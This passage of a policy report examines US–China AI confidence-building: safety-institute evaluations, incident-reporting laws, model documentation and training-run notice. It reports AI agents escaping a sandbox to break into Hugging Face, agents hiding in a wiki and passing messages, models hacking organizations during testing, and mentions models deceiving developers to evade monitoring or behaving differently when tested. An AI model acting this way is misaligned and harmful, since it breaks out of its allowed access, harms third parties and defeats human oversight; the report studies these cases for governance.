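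CAISI later tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in November 2025, and DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. That summer, it assessed two models from Z.ai, another Chinese developer. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* calls the model the most capable yet from a Chinese developer, though behind the leading American models.

In July 2026 Britain's institute joined in. The two institutes evaluated Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, and published their findings a week after its release, before the date by which Moonshot planned to publish the weights. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests:

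- In the first, the model had to turn 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. Kimi K3 never got as far as running its own code on the target. The best models managed it 20 times on average.
- In the second, it attacked a simulated company network in 32 steps, work that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models step 28.5. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

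The institutes also reported that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. They had switched off the safeguards of the closed American models, which is the right way to measure a model's maximum capability. The comparison therefore covers only capability, not whether the American safeguards would have worked.

Beijing could have read the Kimi K3 assessment in two ways. It is more careful than the DeepSeek assessment, acknowledges that the simulated network had no defenders, and found the Chinese model less dangerous than its American competitors. It would have calmed an American official worried about a sudden Chinese lead in hacking. But two allied governments had used jointly developed methods to test a rival's product, then published how well it could attack a network. No Chinese body took part, so nobody was there to question the setup or rerun the tests.

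### Does cooperation among allies build confidence?

China is still outside the network. It had signed the Bletchley Declaration a year before the launch, and Silicon UK's *US To Host International Network of AI Safety Institutes In November* called it "notable by its absence". At the San Francisco meeting, the US Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, warned in a recorded message against letting the Chinese Communist Party "write the rules of the road", according to TIME. In February 2025 China presented a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, which brings together existing universities, laboratories and research bodies. This gave the network an obvious body to talk to, but its ten members were the same in the summer of 2026 as at the launch.

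One can defend the network as a place to work out methods that governments could later use with rivals. The pilot supports this view, because three friendly institutes could not get the same score on a school math test until they compared code. It was much better to discover this while testing Llama than during a dispute with China about a dangerous model. A Chinese institute could already rerun the second exercise without joining the network, because the institutes put the test prompts in a public toolkit and both models they tested have published weights. Its researchers would probably do the Mandarin part better than the network did in 2025, when Australia ran the independent check on the Mandarin prompts.

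The opposing argument is that the network brings together only one side, whereas confidence-building measures are meant for adversaries. On the day the network launched, the United States also announced a task force on AI and national security, whose members included the Pentagon and the National Security Agency (NSA) and whose aims included keeping adversaries from misusing American innovation. The NSA then helped test o1's hacking abilities. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that the allies were pooling their expertise to stay ahead, and CAISI's current mandate explicitly includes much the same goal.

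The second argument describes what has happened so far better than the first. The allies' methods have reached China only through publications and through tests of Chinese models that China had no part in. Shared testing among the allies is graded "used". It has given Britain its own knowledge of what American models can do, which is valuable because Britain doesn't have to rely on the word of a company or the US government. This gives Britain a kind of confidence, but it does not lower the risk of war between rivals.

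Full membership for China would be difficult even if every member wanted it. Members plan to share results from their domestic evaluations, and the US government would not send China its results on hacking or biology. An institute whose duties include evaluating "adversary" systems would also have to work with a country it treats as an adversary. China's representative, an association of research bodies, may not be able to make commitments on behalf of the state.

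A joint exercise on published models and harmless questions would avoid most of these difficulties, because neither side would have to reveal anything secret. Cooperation is now more likely to come through the US–China dialogue than through the network. Bessent expects the two sides to use that dialogue to compare how they test models. If the talks become detailed enough, officials could start with the network's list of reasons why two honest testers get different scores.

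## Incident reports and model documentation required by law or by the G7

Governments took up two other measures from the 2023 workshop, incident sharing and model documentation, but changed them. They required companies to report to them, or agreed with like-minded states on what companies should disclose, rather than exchanging information with rivals. An American developer may now have to report a dangerous accident to a California agency or the EU's AI Office, but no law requires either body to inform the Chinese government.

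### Who has to report an incident

| | California | New York | EU | China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rules | SB 53 | RAISE Act | AI Act and its code of practice | Cybersecurity incident measures |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | November 2025 |
| Trigger | "Critical safety incident" | Same definition | Serious incident involving the company's model | Serious network incident, with or without AI |
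| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most other operators |
| Recipient | Governor's Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, police or another suitable authority | Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Cyberspace regulators; for critical infrastructure, its supervisors and the police |

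The California law has a very high threshold. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights without permission, or alters or steals them, and a person dies or suffers an injury as a result.
- A catastrophic risk causes actual harm. The law reserves "catastrophic" for a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage.
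- A developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or suffers an injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count.

Only the fourth kind can apply before any harm occurs. If a spy stole the weights of the best American model and no one was hurt, the theft would not trigger a report, even though Elmgren and Koh listed model theft among the things the United States and China should warn each other about.

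New York's deadline is much shorter (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), but its threshold for reporting is no lower. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, found that California, New York and Illinois, which has a similar law, define a critical safety incident identically. According to the law firm Davis Polk, New York's new AI office may accept a federal reporting rule in place of its own. California's law has a similar provision. This could matter for diplomacy because the federal government talks to Beijing, and under current California law it receives an incident report only if state officials choose to send one.

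The EU asks for more, and sooner. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which companies can sign to help show that they comply, gives them two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Theft of a model's weights counts as a cybersecurity breach even if no one is hurt.

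The EU reporting deadline runs from when the company learns, or reasonably suspects, that its model was involved in the incident. The first report covers the basic facts, including the company's recommendations to the authorities. The company must then send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. A final report with a root cause analysis is due within 60 days of the resolution. Officials designing a US–China alert could copy this sequence.

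The European Commission also published a template for reporting serious incidents on November 4, 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. The Commission says that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

### China's rules and the OECD framework

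In July 2025, before California passed its law, China and the EU were the only jurisdictions that required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). The two duties have little in common. China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI require a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating it, correct the model and report to the authorities. The measures set no fixed deadline.

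China's cybersecurity rules set much stricter reporting deadlines, but they apply to network operators, and whether an incident must be reported depends on how much damage it does. The rules would certainly cover a runaway AI agent that took down a power company's systems, but they might not cover one that escaped a laboratory's controls without doing damage. Chinese regulators could therefore have many reports on forbidden text and very few on loss of control, the subject Americans most want to discuss.

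The OECD has tried to make national reports comparable. In 2025 it published a common reporting framework with 29 criteria, including the system involved, the harm and the people affected. It also runs the AI Incidents Monitor, which gathers cases from news reports. In draft guidance on a separate duty for high-risk AI systems, the European Commission (2025) said EU incident monitoring would align with the OECD framework "wherever possible".

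A shared form would help governments that had already decided to exchange reports, but the OECD framework does not require them to exchange any. Although China is not an OECD member, it could use the published criteria, which would be a reasonable starting point for agreeing with the United States on what an alert should contain.

### The Hugging Face break-in under these rules

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was the first big test of the reporting laws. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16 and attributed it to an autonomous AI agent. On July 21, OpenAI said its models were responsible.

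California did not require a report. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* attributes this partly to an exception for safety evaluations, but the exception covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI had designed this one to measure hacking. Arnold and Llerena thought the harder requirement to meet was materially increased catastrophic risk, because the attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage. They concluded that the law arguably did not apply.

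At a hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services agreed that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. In October, Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reported that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had since served OpenAI with a subpoena for details about the security and risks of its models. The state had to use its investigative powers to seek information it had not obtained through its reporting law.

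New York's law was not yet in force, and its identical definition would probably have led to the same result.

OpenAI did contact the EU's AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the break-in was reportable under EU law but that future incidents may not be. One possible gap is that the duty to report begins only when a company places a model on the market, and OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible was an unreleased research model. OpenAI did not describe another model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, as unreleased, which strengthens the case for a duty to report. OpenAI knew of its models' role by July 21, so if the five-day limit applied, the report was due no later than July 26.

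OpenAI also said it had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, without naming them all. The public learned a good deal from the two companies and the outside investigators OpenAI let in. But Mission Local reports that the investigators could examine only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed irregularities in May. They also agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards had worked.

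None of these rules would have led to China being warned. California's law allows, but does not require, officials to share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or state agencies, and it names no foreign recipient. It also exempts the reports from public records requests. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly summary of anonymized, combined information from the reports.

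Article 78(5) of the EU AI Act allows, but does not require, the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with countries outside the EU that have signed confidentiality agreements. Arnold and Llerena recommend that the United States and its close allies use this provision, but do not suggest extending it to rivals.

China's rules would be no more help to Washington. A Chinese company hit by the same agents might have had to alert its own regulators within hours, but those regulators would have had no duty to tell the Americans. China's 2021 rules on software flaws also forbid anyone to give details of an unpublished flaw to a foreign organization other than the product's maker. That could have limited what the Americans were told in a case like this one, where the agents got out by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. The incident channel agreed in September is the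 only arrangement under which either government has committed to warning the other.

### Later cases and stricter rules

Reporting duties also depend on the company noticing an incident and recognizing it as one. Outside researchers discovered OpenAI agents that had spent two months in a dormant German-language wiki, writing about 18,000 posts and passing messages to each other. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says the Commission confirmed it had received a report but would not say when. The agents stole nothing and did no measurable harm, so it is unclear which EU deadline applied, if any.

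Anthropic disclosed similar trouble on July 31, saying its models had hacked into three organizations during testing, according to Fortune (2026). JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026) reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had informed EU officials about unauthorized cyber activity.

There is now pressure for wider duties. In August, OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The next month, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). In November, his office released what it called "next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight" (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading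 AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). A lower threshold would give American officials more information to share with Beijing but would not require them to share it.

### Model documentation

Governments could adopt documentation more easily than the other measures because the leading companies were already writing model cards and system cards. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model. The report, which can be a system card, must state the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on them. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also use it to summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved.

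In the EU, the regulator receives more information about models than the public does. Companies that sign the code give the AI Office a full Model Report, with no redactions unless national security law requires them. They publish a summary only where it is needed to assess or reduce serious risks, and they can remove commercially sensitive details or anything that would weaken their safeguards. On request, the AI Office can also obtain a detailed description of a model's architecture and of the tests the company ran.

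European officials can therefore learn much more about an American model than Chinese officials can. The AI Act also applies to Chinese companies that offer their models in Europe, and Fortune named DeepSeek among the companies the AI Office would monitor. The Office could learn a fair amount about both countries' models, but it has no duty to explain either country's models to the other.

The G7 chose a voluntary questionnaire. In 2023, under Japan's presidency, its members began the Hiroshima AI Process and agreed on a code of conduct for organizations that develop advanced AI. The OECD opened a reporting framework for the code in February 2025. Developers describe how they:

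- identify and evaluate risks, for instance by red teaming
- manage those risks and keep their models secure
- publish information about what their systems can do
- govern themselves and handle incidents
- help people recognize AI-generated content
- invest in safety research
- use AI for the wider public good

The OECD publishes the answers but does not check whether they are true. Twenty organizations had filed by mid-2025, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several Japanese companies, but none was Chinese. The questions mostly cover a company's procedures, so a reader can learn that the company tests for dangerous abilities without learning what it found in any particular model.

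Since September 2025, Chinese law has required AI-generated content to carry visible labels and hidden markers in its files. EU law has required machine-readable marks on such content since August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

### What a rival can learn from public documents

The best argument for counting these laws as a kind of confidence-building is that rivals can read the public documents too. A Chinese official can read an American system card the day it is published, without a summit or a working group. The card may show which dangerous abilities the company tested for, how the model scored and what safeguards it has. This information can correct exaggerated fears about a new model.

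Legal duties also make the documents somewhat more believable. Shoker and colleagues had worried that a rival could not verify a system card. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation. The fine is small for such a company, but an investigation and a public trial would cost it more. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) points out that California's choices in carrying out the law could also influence rules elsewhere.

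The documents are much less useful on the questions that most worry a rival government. SB 53 allows a company to redact whatever it must to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or American national security. Companies submit assessments of models they use only internally to the state in confidence. The law excludes lawful activity of the federal government from its definition of catastrophic risk, and it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. The Chinese military would not learn from a transparency report whether the Pentagon had connected a model to its targeting systems.

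Companies may also leave out things they promised to include. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said in September that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to, including on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). That is still an allegation, but a foreign reader could not easily tell whether a company had no assessment or had a reassuring one it had not yet posted.

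A government exchange would also leave out much of what the documents omit. The United States is not going to send China a list of its military AI systems. It is fairer to compare the documents with what rivals might realistically tell each other, such as how they test civilian models and what went wrong in a recent accident. Public documents already supply part of the information about testing. They are a poor source on recent accidents, because they come out on the company's schedule and give a worried government no way to ask questions.

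The flow of information is also lopsided. Chinese developers must submit a security assessment before offering many generative AI services to the public. The Cyberspace Administration publishes lists of registered services, but not the assessments. American officials can test the many Chinese models whose weights are public, as CAISI has done, but they have no Chinese equivalent of SB 53's transparency reports.

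## Notification, joint exercises and shared testing between rivals

A government can read its rival's system cards, but it learns more by asking questions, watching a test or being told about a risky step in advance. No public record has surfaced of the United States and China making an agreement on drone incidents, giving each other advance notice of AI tests or training runs, holding a joint exercise for officials, or exchanging safety evaluations. The exchange of evaluations has come closest, because Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that he expected one.

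### An incidents agreement for drones

A Russian fighter dumped fuel and flew in front of an uncrewed American aircraft. According to War on the Rocks' *Uncrewed but Confident*, this would have violated the Incidents at Sea agreement if the American aircraft had carried a crew.

The autonomous incidents agreement that CNAS (2021) proposed would require each military to decide how its drones behave near foreign forces, program them accordingly, tell the other side where it might send them, and name officers who could answer questions quickly.

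Neither side would have to show its software, but each would reveal its patrol areas and how its drones react when someone approaches, which a rival could exploit. If a navy announced that its drone boats always turn away at 500 meters, a few fishing boats could herd them out of a disputed area without firing a shot. Other crews might also misunderstand markings that show how autonomous a drone is. CNAS notes that operators have caused accidents by misunderstanding their own automated systems, and a foreign crew would know much less about the drone in front of it.

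Most of the known work on this agreement is unofficial. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, gave CNAS $100,000 to study whether the agreement was feasible. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a workshop for the project, attended by experts from AI companies, governments and militaries. One participant thought people had spent more hours on confidence-building measures for uncrewed systems that day than in all the time before it. In March 2024, CNAS published *Autonomy and International Stability*, which applies such measures to the Indo-Pacific. There had also been some interest within the Chinese military. Zhou Bo, a senior colonel, argued in a February 2020 article for US–China measures on military AI, using the 1972 agreement as his example.

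The nearest official step came at the September 2026 summit, where the United States and China agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Those communications would help officers talk after two drones collided, but they don't require drones to keep a safe distance from each other.

Russia Matters' *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare* argues that now is a good time for an agreement, because militaries can already use the technology but its final form is not yet settled. It also cites the International Civil Aviation Organization's work on model regulations for uncrewed aircraft, but those rules are civil and the hard cases involve military drones.

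A more basic concern is that confidence-building measures may be ineffective in a full-blown crisis, as scenario exercises reported in War on the Rocks suggest. The exercises also suggest that uncrewed systems could themselves be stabilizing in such a crisis, presumably because a government that loses a drone has no pilot's death to avenge. If the measures do fail in crises, an agreement would be most useful in ordinary periods of tension, which is also when the 1972 agreement was most useful.

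The autonomous incidents agreement has a provisional grade of "ignored" between rivals because no government is publicly known to have proposed it to another. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests building the agreement on the existing US–China maritime talks, where officers may already have raised drones in private. A published account of such a conversation would raise the grade to "discussed".

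### Advance notice

Governments have long experience with advance notice of military activity. Puscas traces the practice to Helsinki in 1975, where 35 states agreed on voluntary notification and observation of major military activities. The Stockholm Document of 1986 made such measures verifiable, and the Vienna Document of 1990 included on-site inspections and annual exchanges of military information.

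For AI, the CNAS proposal covers notice of where autonomous systems might operate. None of the three catalogs proposes notice of a large training run, the months-long computation that produces a new frontier model, though this would be a natural extension of the same idea. The closest measure in the 2023 workshop proceedings is a less demanding one from Shoker and colleagues, who suggested that states could name the officials who approve worrying AI capabilities, or simply define which capabilities need extra approval.

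Some governments have required companies to notify them about large AI training runs. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required developers to tell the US government about runs above 10^26 operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that training a general-purpose model will take more than 10^25 operations. Neither rule provided for sharing these notices with rival governments.

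The September 2026 texts that ChinaTechNews quotes do not mention advance notice, and the incident channel would carry a warning only after something had gone wrong. Advance notice between rivals of AI tests, deployments and training runs therefore counts as "ignored".

### A worked example: notice of a large training run

Advance notice of a military exercise reassures a rival because the rival will see the troops moving anyway and might mistake them for an invasion force. But an AI training run looks from outside like any other busy data center, so notice alone would not explain anything the rival had already seen. Telling officials in Beijing that an American company was about to start its largest run ever might alarm them and would not reassure them.

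To reassure a rival, notice of a training run would have to describe what the developer will do if the model turns out to be dangerous. Notification would also have to be routine. If each country announced every training run above an agreed size, a rival that trusted the sender could take silence to mean that no such run was under way.

For example, Washington might tell Beijing that an American company will start a training run on February 1, using 100,000 chips for 100 days.

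| Item | Why Beijing would want it | What it would give away | How Beijing could check it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer and site | A known company is less alarming than an unknown military program | A target for spies and saboteurs | Satellite images would show the building but not what the chips are doing |
| Start date and length | Officials would know when to ask questions | The likely release date of the next model | Heat and power use, which would look similar if the chips were serving customers |
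| Size: about 3.5 × 10^26 operations | It shows how far the run exceeds earlier ones | How many chips the company has and how well it uses them | A rough calculation from power use |
| Purpose: a general-purpose civilian model | It rules out a dedicated weapons program, if true | Little | No good check, since the military could adapt the model later |
| Tests during the run, and results that would pause it | It shows that someone is looking for danger and has a plan | Which dangerous abilities the company expects | Comparison with the system card after release; Beijing's own tests if it can get access |
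| A contact who can answer questions | Beijing could ask about a rumor before acting on it | A name and a telephone number | A call |

The size follows from multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the share of that speed the company really gets, and the time. If each chip can do 10^15 operations a second and the company gets 40 percent of that, the sum for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, is:

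100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10^26 operations

Beijing could estimate the size of the run from the site's electricity use. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the site would draw 140 megawatts. If analysts knew the type of chip, could estimate the power to within 20 percent from images of the cooling equipment and power lines, and guessed that the company got between 30 and 50 percent of the chips' maximum speed, their estimate would range from about 2.1 × 10^26 to 5.2 × 10^26 operations. They would catch a company that had understated its run tenfold, but would miss one whose run was 50 percent larger than Washington declared.

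This check also depends on the run taking place at one site and the chips doing nothing else. A company could split the work among several data centers, or run it in a building that normally serves customers. Satellite images would be even less useful for finding an undeclared run.

A better check is possible in principle. During the run, the company could compute a digital fingerprint of the model every few days and hand it over immediately. The fingerprint would reveal nothing about the model, but the company could not change it later. If a dispute arose, an inspector would start from the model saved at one fingerprint, repeat the short stretch of training that followed, and check whether the result matched the next fingerprint. Small differences between chips would complicate the comparison. The larger obstacle is that the inspector would need the model, some of the training data and many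 chips, and neither government is likely to give the other's inspector access to the model or the data.

If China sent the notice, the number and type of chips would show American officials how well their export controls were working, and the site might reveal a foreign data center they had not yet restricted. Beijing would probably want to give a wide range for the size and leave out the site, which would make the notice harder to check.

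The pause conditions would be the most reassuring part and the hardest to agree on. A promise to pause if a test goes badly is close to a promise to slow down, and *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) points out that Bessent's plans for the dialogue include no commitment to slow development. It also quotes Trump telling CBS "I don't mind guardrails" while worrying that regulation could put the United States in "a deep second position". In September, China's foreign ministry had dismissed calls to slow frontier models. A notice with only a date, a size and a contact would be easier to get, but Beijing could reasonably question its purpose.

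### Joint exercises and red teaming

Shoker and colleagues thought table-top exercises could help states understand each other's emergency procedures and spot weaknesses in their own. Rivals could hold one for the officials who would handle an AI incident.

The organizers of a joint exercise might tell both teams that an AI agent has disrupted a port's computers. An hour later, they reveal that the traces lead to a company in one of the two countries, and then that newspapers are calling the disruption an attack. At each stage, the teams decide whom to call and what to tell the other side. Only the organizers know that nobody ordered the intrusion. Afterwards, the teams might discover that one team had waited for a leader's approval before replying and the other had taken the delay as an admission of guilt.

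That discovery would be valuable, but a rival would also learn how slowly the government makes decisions and who has to approve them. Officials could protect themselves by playing a simplified version of their government, or by misleading the other team about how they would behave in a real incident. The exercise would then be less useful, though participants would still have met the people they might one day need to call.

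Joint red teaming would require both governments to send testers to attack the same model, preferably one with published weights. Shoker and colleagues observe that red teaming often means discovering what a model can do, which takes little background in machine learning. Biologists and diplomats could therefore take part. Each side would reveal some of its jailbreaks and which dangers it takes seriously enough to test for.

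The workshop participants suggested adding foundation models to Locked Shields, the annual cyber exercise run by a NATO center, or having UNIDIR host a red-teaming exercise. More than 2,000 experts from 32 countries attended Locked Shields in 2022. A NATO center is an unlikely host for Chinese officials, so UNIDIR would be the better choice for rivals. Even a UNIDIR exercise might be difficult, since simulations are hard to organize where trust is low, according to the proceedings.

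The closest official step is the A Coruña text, which suggests joint table-top exercises, but neither the United States nor China endorsed it. Joint exercises count as "discussed" between the two countries only because officials from both attended an official meeting where the idea came up. Shared red teaming between governments was not in the text and counts as "ignored".

Unofficial exercises are harder to assess. Shoker and colleagues mention table-top exercises between competitors in Track II settings, which serving officials sometimes attend as private individuals. American and Chinese officials may well have taken part in such an exercise on AI. This would not meet the proposal for an exercise between governments, but the officials would have learned much the same things.

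### Exchanging tests and results

Proposals for sharing evaluations range from cautious to ambitious. Puscas listed only voluntarily publishing good practice and lessons learned. CNAS suggested that militaries release details of how they test AI without revealing what particular systems can do. The United States similarly promotes strict legal reviews of weapons but keeps the reviews private. The workshop proceedings go further and mention the idea of allies and adversaries developing baseline tests together.

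How much a government reveals by sharing an AI test depends on which part it shares. Describing the method, such as how many attempts a model gets and which tools it may use, reveals little. A result shows what a particular model can do and perhaps where its safeguards are weak. The test questions would be the most useful part, because the other side could rerun the test, but in biology the questions themselves can be dangerous. A developer could also train its model on them, which would make the model's later scores on that test worthless.

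At a Brookings Institution event in October 2026, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested technical subjects on which the United States and China could exchange information without accepting binding limits. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that these included how to test models that behave differently once they recognize a test, and how to build sandboxes (closed computer environments for testing) that "are actually going to constrain these models". Kyle Chan of Brookings proposed "selective sharing", which could start with limited information about incidents, including those already public. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, said arms control was not a suitable framework because he thought the two sides saw the risks too differently and lacked the data. He thought standards and guidelines were more realistic.

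Sheehan's subjects seem a good place to start because both governments want to keep a model inside its sandbox, whatever they intend to do with it afterwards. The old objection that better testing could also make a rival's military systems more reliable still applies, but advice on containing a model probably helps a weapons program less than advice on improving the model.

Bessent's speech of November 10 is the strongest evidence that officials have taken the idea up. The exchange he described would cover best practices for testing, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), but he did not promise to share results. Ten days later, after the Shenzhen summit, he told CNBC that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, as AsiaOne reported. The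 two positions are compatible, since a government that fears a rival's models has good reason to ask how the rival tests them. No report has surfaced that the exchange took place.

The exchange of test methods between rivals counts as "discussed" rather than "stated" because only the American government has put it in a public text. The exchange of results or test questions has not reached the "discussed" level.

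### What public sources can establish

A published agreement proves that two governments accepted its wording, and readouts from both sides are good evidence that they met. Bessent's speech is weaker evidence. It shows what the US government wanted to announce, but China's September text did not mention testing, so his statement about what "the two sides" expected needs Chinese confirmation.

Governments also have good reasons to keep useful conversations private. CNAS points out that officials can address a single audience in private and may feel less pressure to save face or look strong. UNIDIR held its May 2024 workshop under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not identify who said it. Readers of the published account can therefore see that delegates liked the idea of military talks about escalation, but cannot tell whether any American or Chinese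 delegate did.

Some measures would be much harder to hide than others. An incidents agreement for drones would be useless unless captains, pilots and drone operators knew the rules, and someone would probably disclose it. A notice about a training run could pass between two officials and stay secret for years. It could still reassure both governments without public knowledge.

Public silence is therefore stronger evidence against some arrangements than others. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an observer starts with a 10 percent chance that two governments have a particular arrangement. If such an arrangement would become public 90 percent of the time, silence lowers that chance to about 1 percent. If it would become public only 20 percent of the time, silence lowers the chance only to about 8 percent. This is why "ignored" is a fairly safe grade for the drone agreement and a much less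 certain one for private notices.

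## How far each proposed measure got, and whether the proposals caused it

The table below gives the highest grade each measure in the three catalogs reached, even if work on it later stopped. It also includes the acknowledgment of severe risks at Bletchley, a kind of statement of principle. The allies column also covers looser groups, such as the states that endorsed the REAIM summit texts. The rows down to the ban on uncrewed nuclear platforms are stated measures, and the rest are working measures.

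| Measure | Among allies | United States–China | Deciding event |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Principles for military AI | Stated | Stated | REAIM Call to Action, 2023 |
| National AI strategies | Stated | Stated | REAIM Call to Action, 2023 |
| Acknowledgment of severe AI risks | Stated | Stated | Bletchley Declaration, 2023 |
| Human control of nuclear launch decisions | Stated | Stated | Western pledge, 2022; Lima, 2024 |
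| Ban on uncrewed platforms that carry nuclear weapons | Ignored | Ignored | Absent from the nuclear pledges |
| Official talks on AI | Used | Used | Declaration plenary and Geneva, 2024 |
| Shared civilian safety research | Set up | Set up | International AI Safety Report, 2025 |
| Crisis hotline or incident channel | Stated | Stated | A Coruña and Washington, 2026 |
| Incident sharing | Stated | Stated | Seoul Statement of Intent, 2024; Washington, 2026 |
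| Sharing of evaluations and datasets | Used | Discussed | Institutes' joint tests; Bessent's speech, 2026 |
| Collaborative red teaming | Used | Ignored | US–UK tests of Claude, 2024 |
| Shared military testing practice | Set up | Discussed | Declaration working group and Seoul summit, 2024 |
| Model documentation | Set up | Ignored | G7 reporting framework, 2025 |
| Table-top exercises | Stated | Discussed | A Coruña, 2026 |
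| Openness about legal reviews of weapons | Stated | Discussed | A Coruña, 2026 |
| Content provenance | Stated | Ignored | G7 code of conduct, 2023 |
| UN expert group on confidence-building | Discussed | Ignored | UNIDIR workshop, 2024 |
| Advance notice of deployments | Ignored | Ignored | No public agreement |
| Rules, markings and exclusion areas for autonomous systems | Ignored | Ignored | No public agreement |

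### Two patterns and their exceptions

Stated measures went much further than working ones between the United States and China. Both governments endorsed four of the five stated measures, but they have arrangements in place for only two of the 14 working measures. The gap is smaller among allies, which set up or used six of the 14, so the preference for stated measures is mainly a feature of relations between rivals.

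Allies are ahead of the two rivals on eight measures, level on 11 and behind on none. All eight are working measures, so allies have no lead on stated measures, even though they have signed more texts.

The ban on uncrewed nuclear platforms is an exception to the first pattern, since it would require only a pledge and no government is known to have made one. Official talks are the opposite exception, since they require more than a pledge and the two rivals have still held them. Those talks were civilian, whereas the catalogs mostly proposed military ones.

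The hotline is the one measure on which the United States and China, though rivals, are arguably ahead of the A Coruña text. They agreed to establish a channel, while the text only invites states to consider one. The channel still ranks no higher than "stated". Brown (2026) reported in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* on October 3, a week after the two governments published their texts, that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still planned to propose a notification process to Beijing.

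These counts depend on how one divides up the catalogs. The US–China grades for the hotline and for incident sharing both rest on a single sentence in the September texts. Two of the stated grades depend on China having endorsed the 2023 Call to Action, which one Reuters report contradicts. Without those two grades, stated measures would still lead, but by less.

### Authors who entered government

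A government can adopt a measure that a catalog proposed without having read the catalog. The clearest personal link between a catalog and government action is Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote the CNAS catalog in January 2021 and joined the Pentagon in April 2022, ten months before the United States presented the Political Declaration. According to *Rules of Engagement*, a profile from the University of Pennsylvania, where he teaches, Horowitz wrote the Declaration. But he called it a collaboration across the US government in *The State of DOD AI and Autonomy Policy* (2024), an interview at the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

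So someone who knew the catalog well helped write the Declaration, but he may not have drawn on the catalog. In the CSIS interview, he presented the Declaration as a continuation of Pentagon policy, including a directive on autonomous weapons that dates from about eight years before the catalog. The Declaration's contents support his account. Steene and Jenks traced several clauses to existing Pentagon rules, and the Declaration omits the autonomous incidents agreement at the center of the CNAS catalog. The nuclear passage in the first version matched a CNAS item, but its wording came from the Western pledge of 2022.

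The catalog may still have influenced the decision to issue a declaration at all, since it listed public statements of principle. Only internal papers could show whether it did.

There is stronger evidence that UNIDIR had influence, though over texts that matter less to the main rivals. Delegates scored its options in May 2024, the study came out in July, and in September the Seoul Blueprint became the first REAIM text to mention confidence-building measures. UNIDIR's Yasmin Afina also advised on the process that led to the Pathways to Action, which list several such measures. The timing and her role are both consistent with UNIDIR's influence. But the Pathways also mention crisis communication, which was not among UNIDIR's ten options, so the drafters must have had another source or thought of it themselves.

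More links of this kind are likely. Oliver Guest, who led the IAPS team that designed an AI incident channel, has since joined Britain's AI Security Institute, according to Elmgren and Koh.

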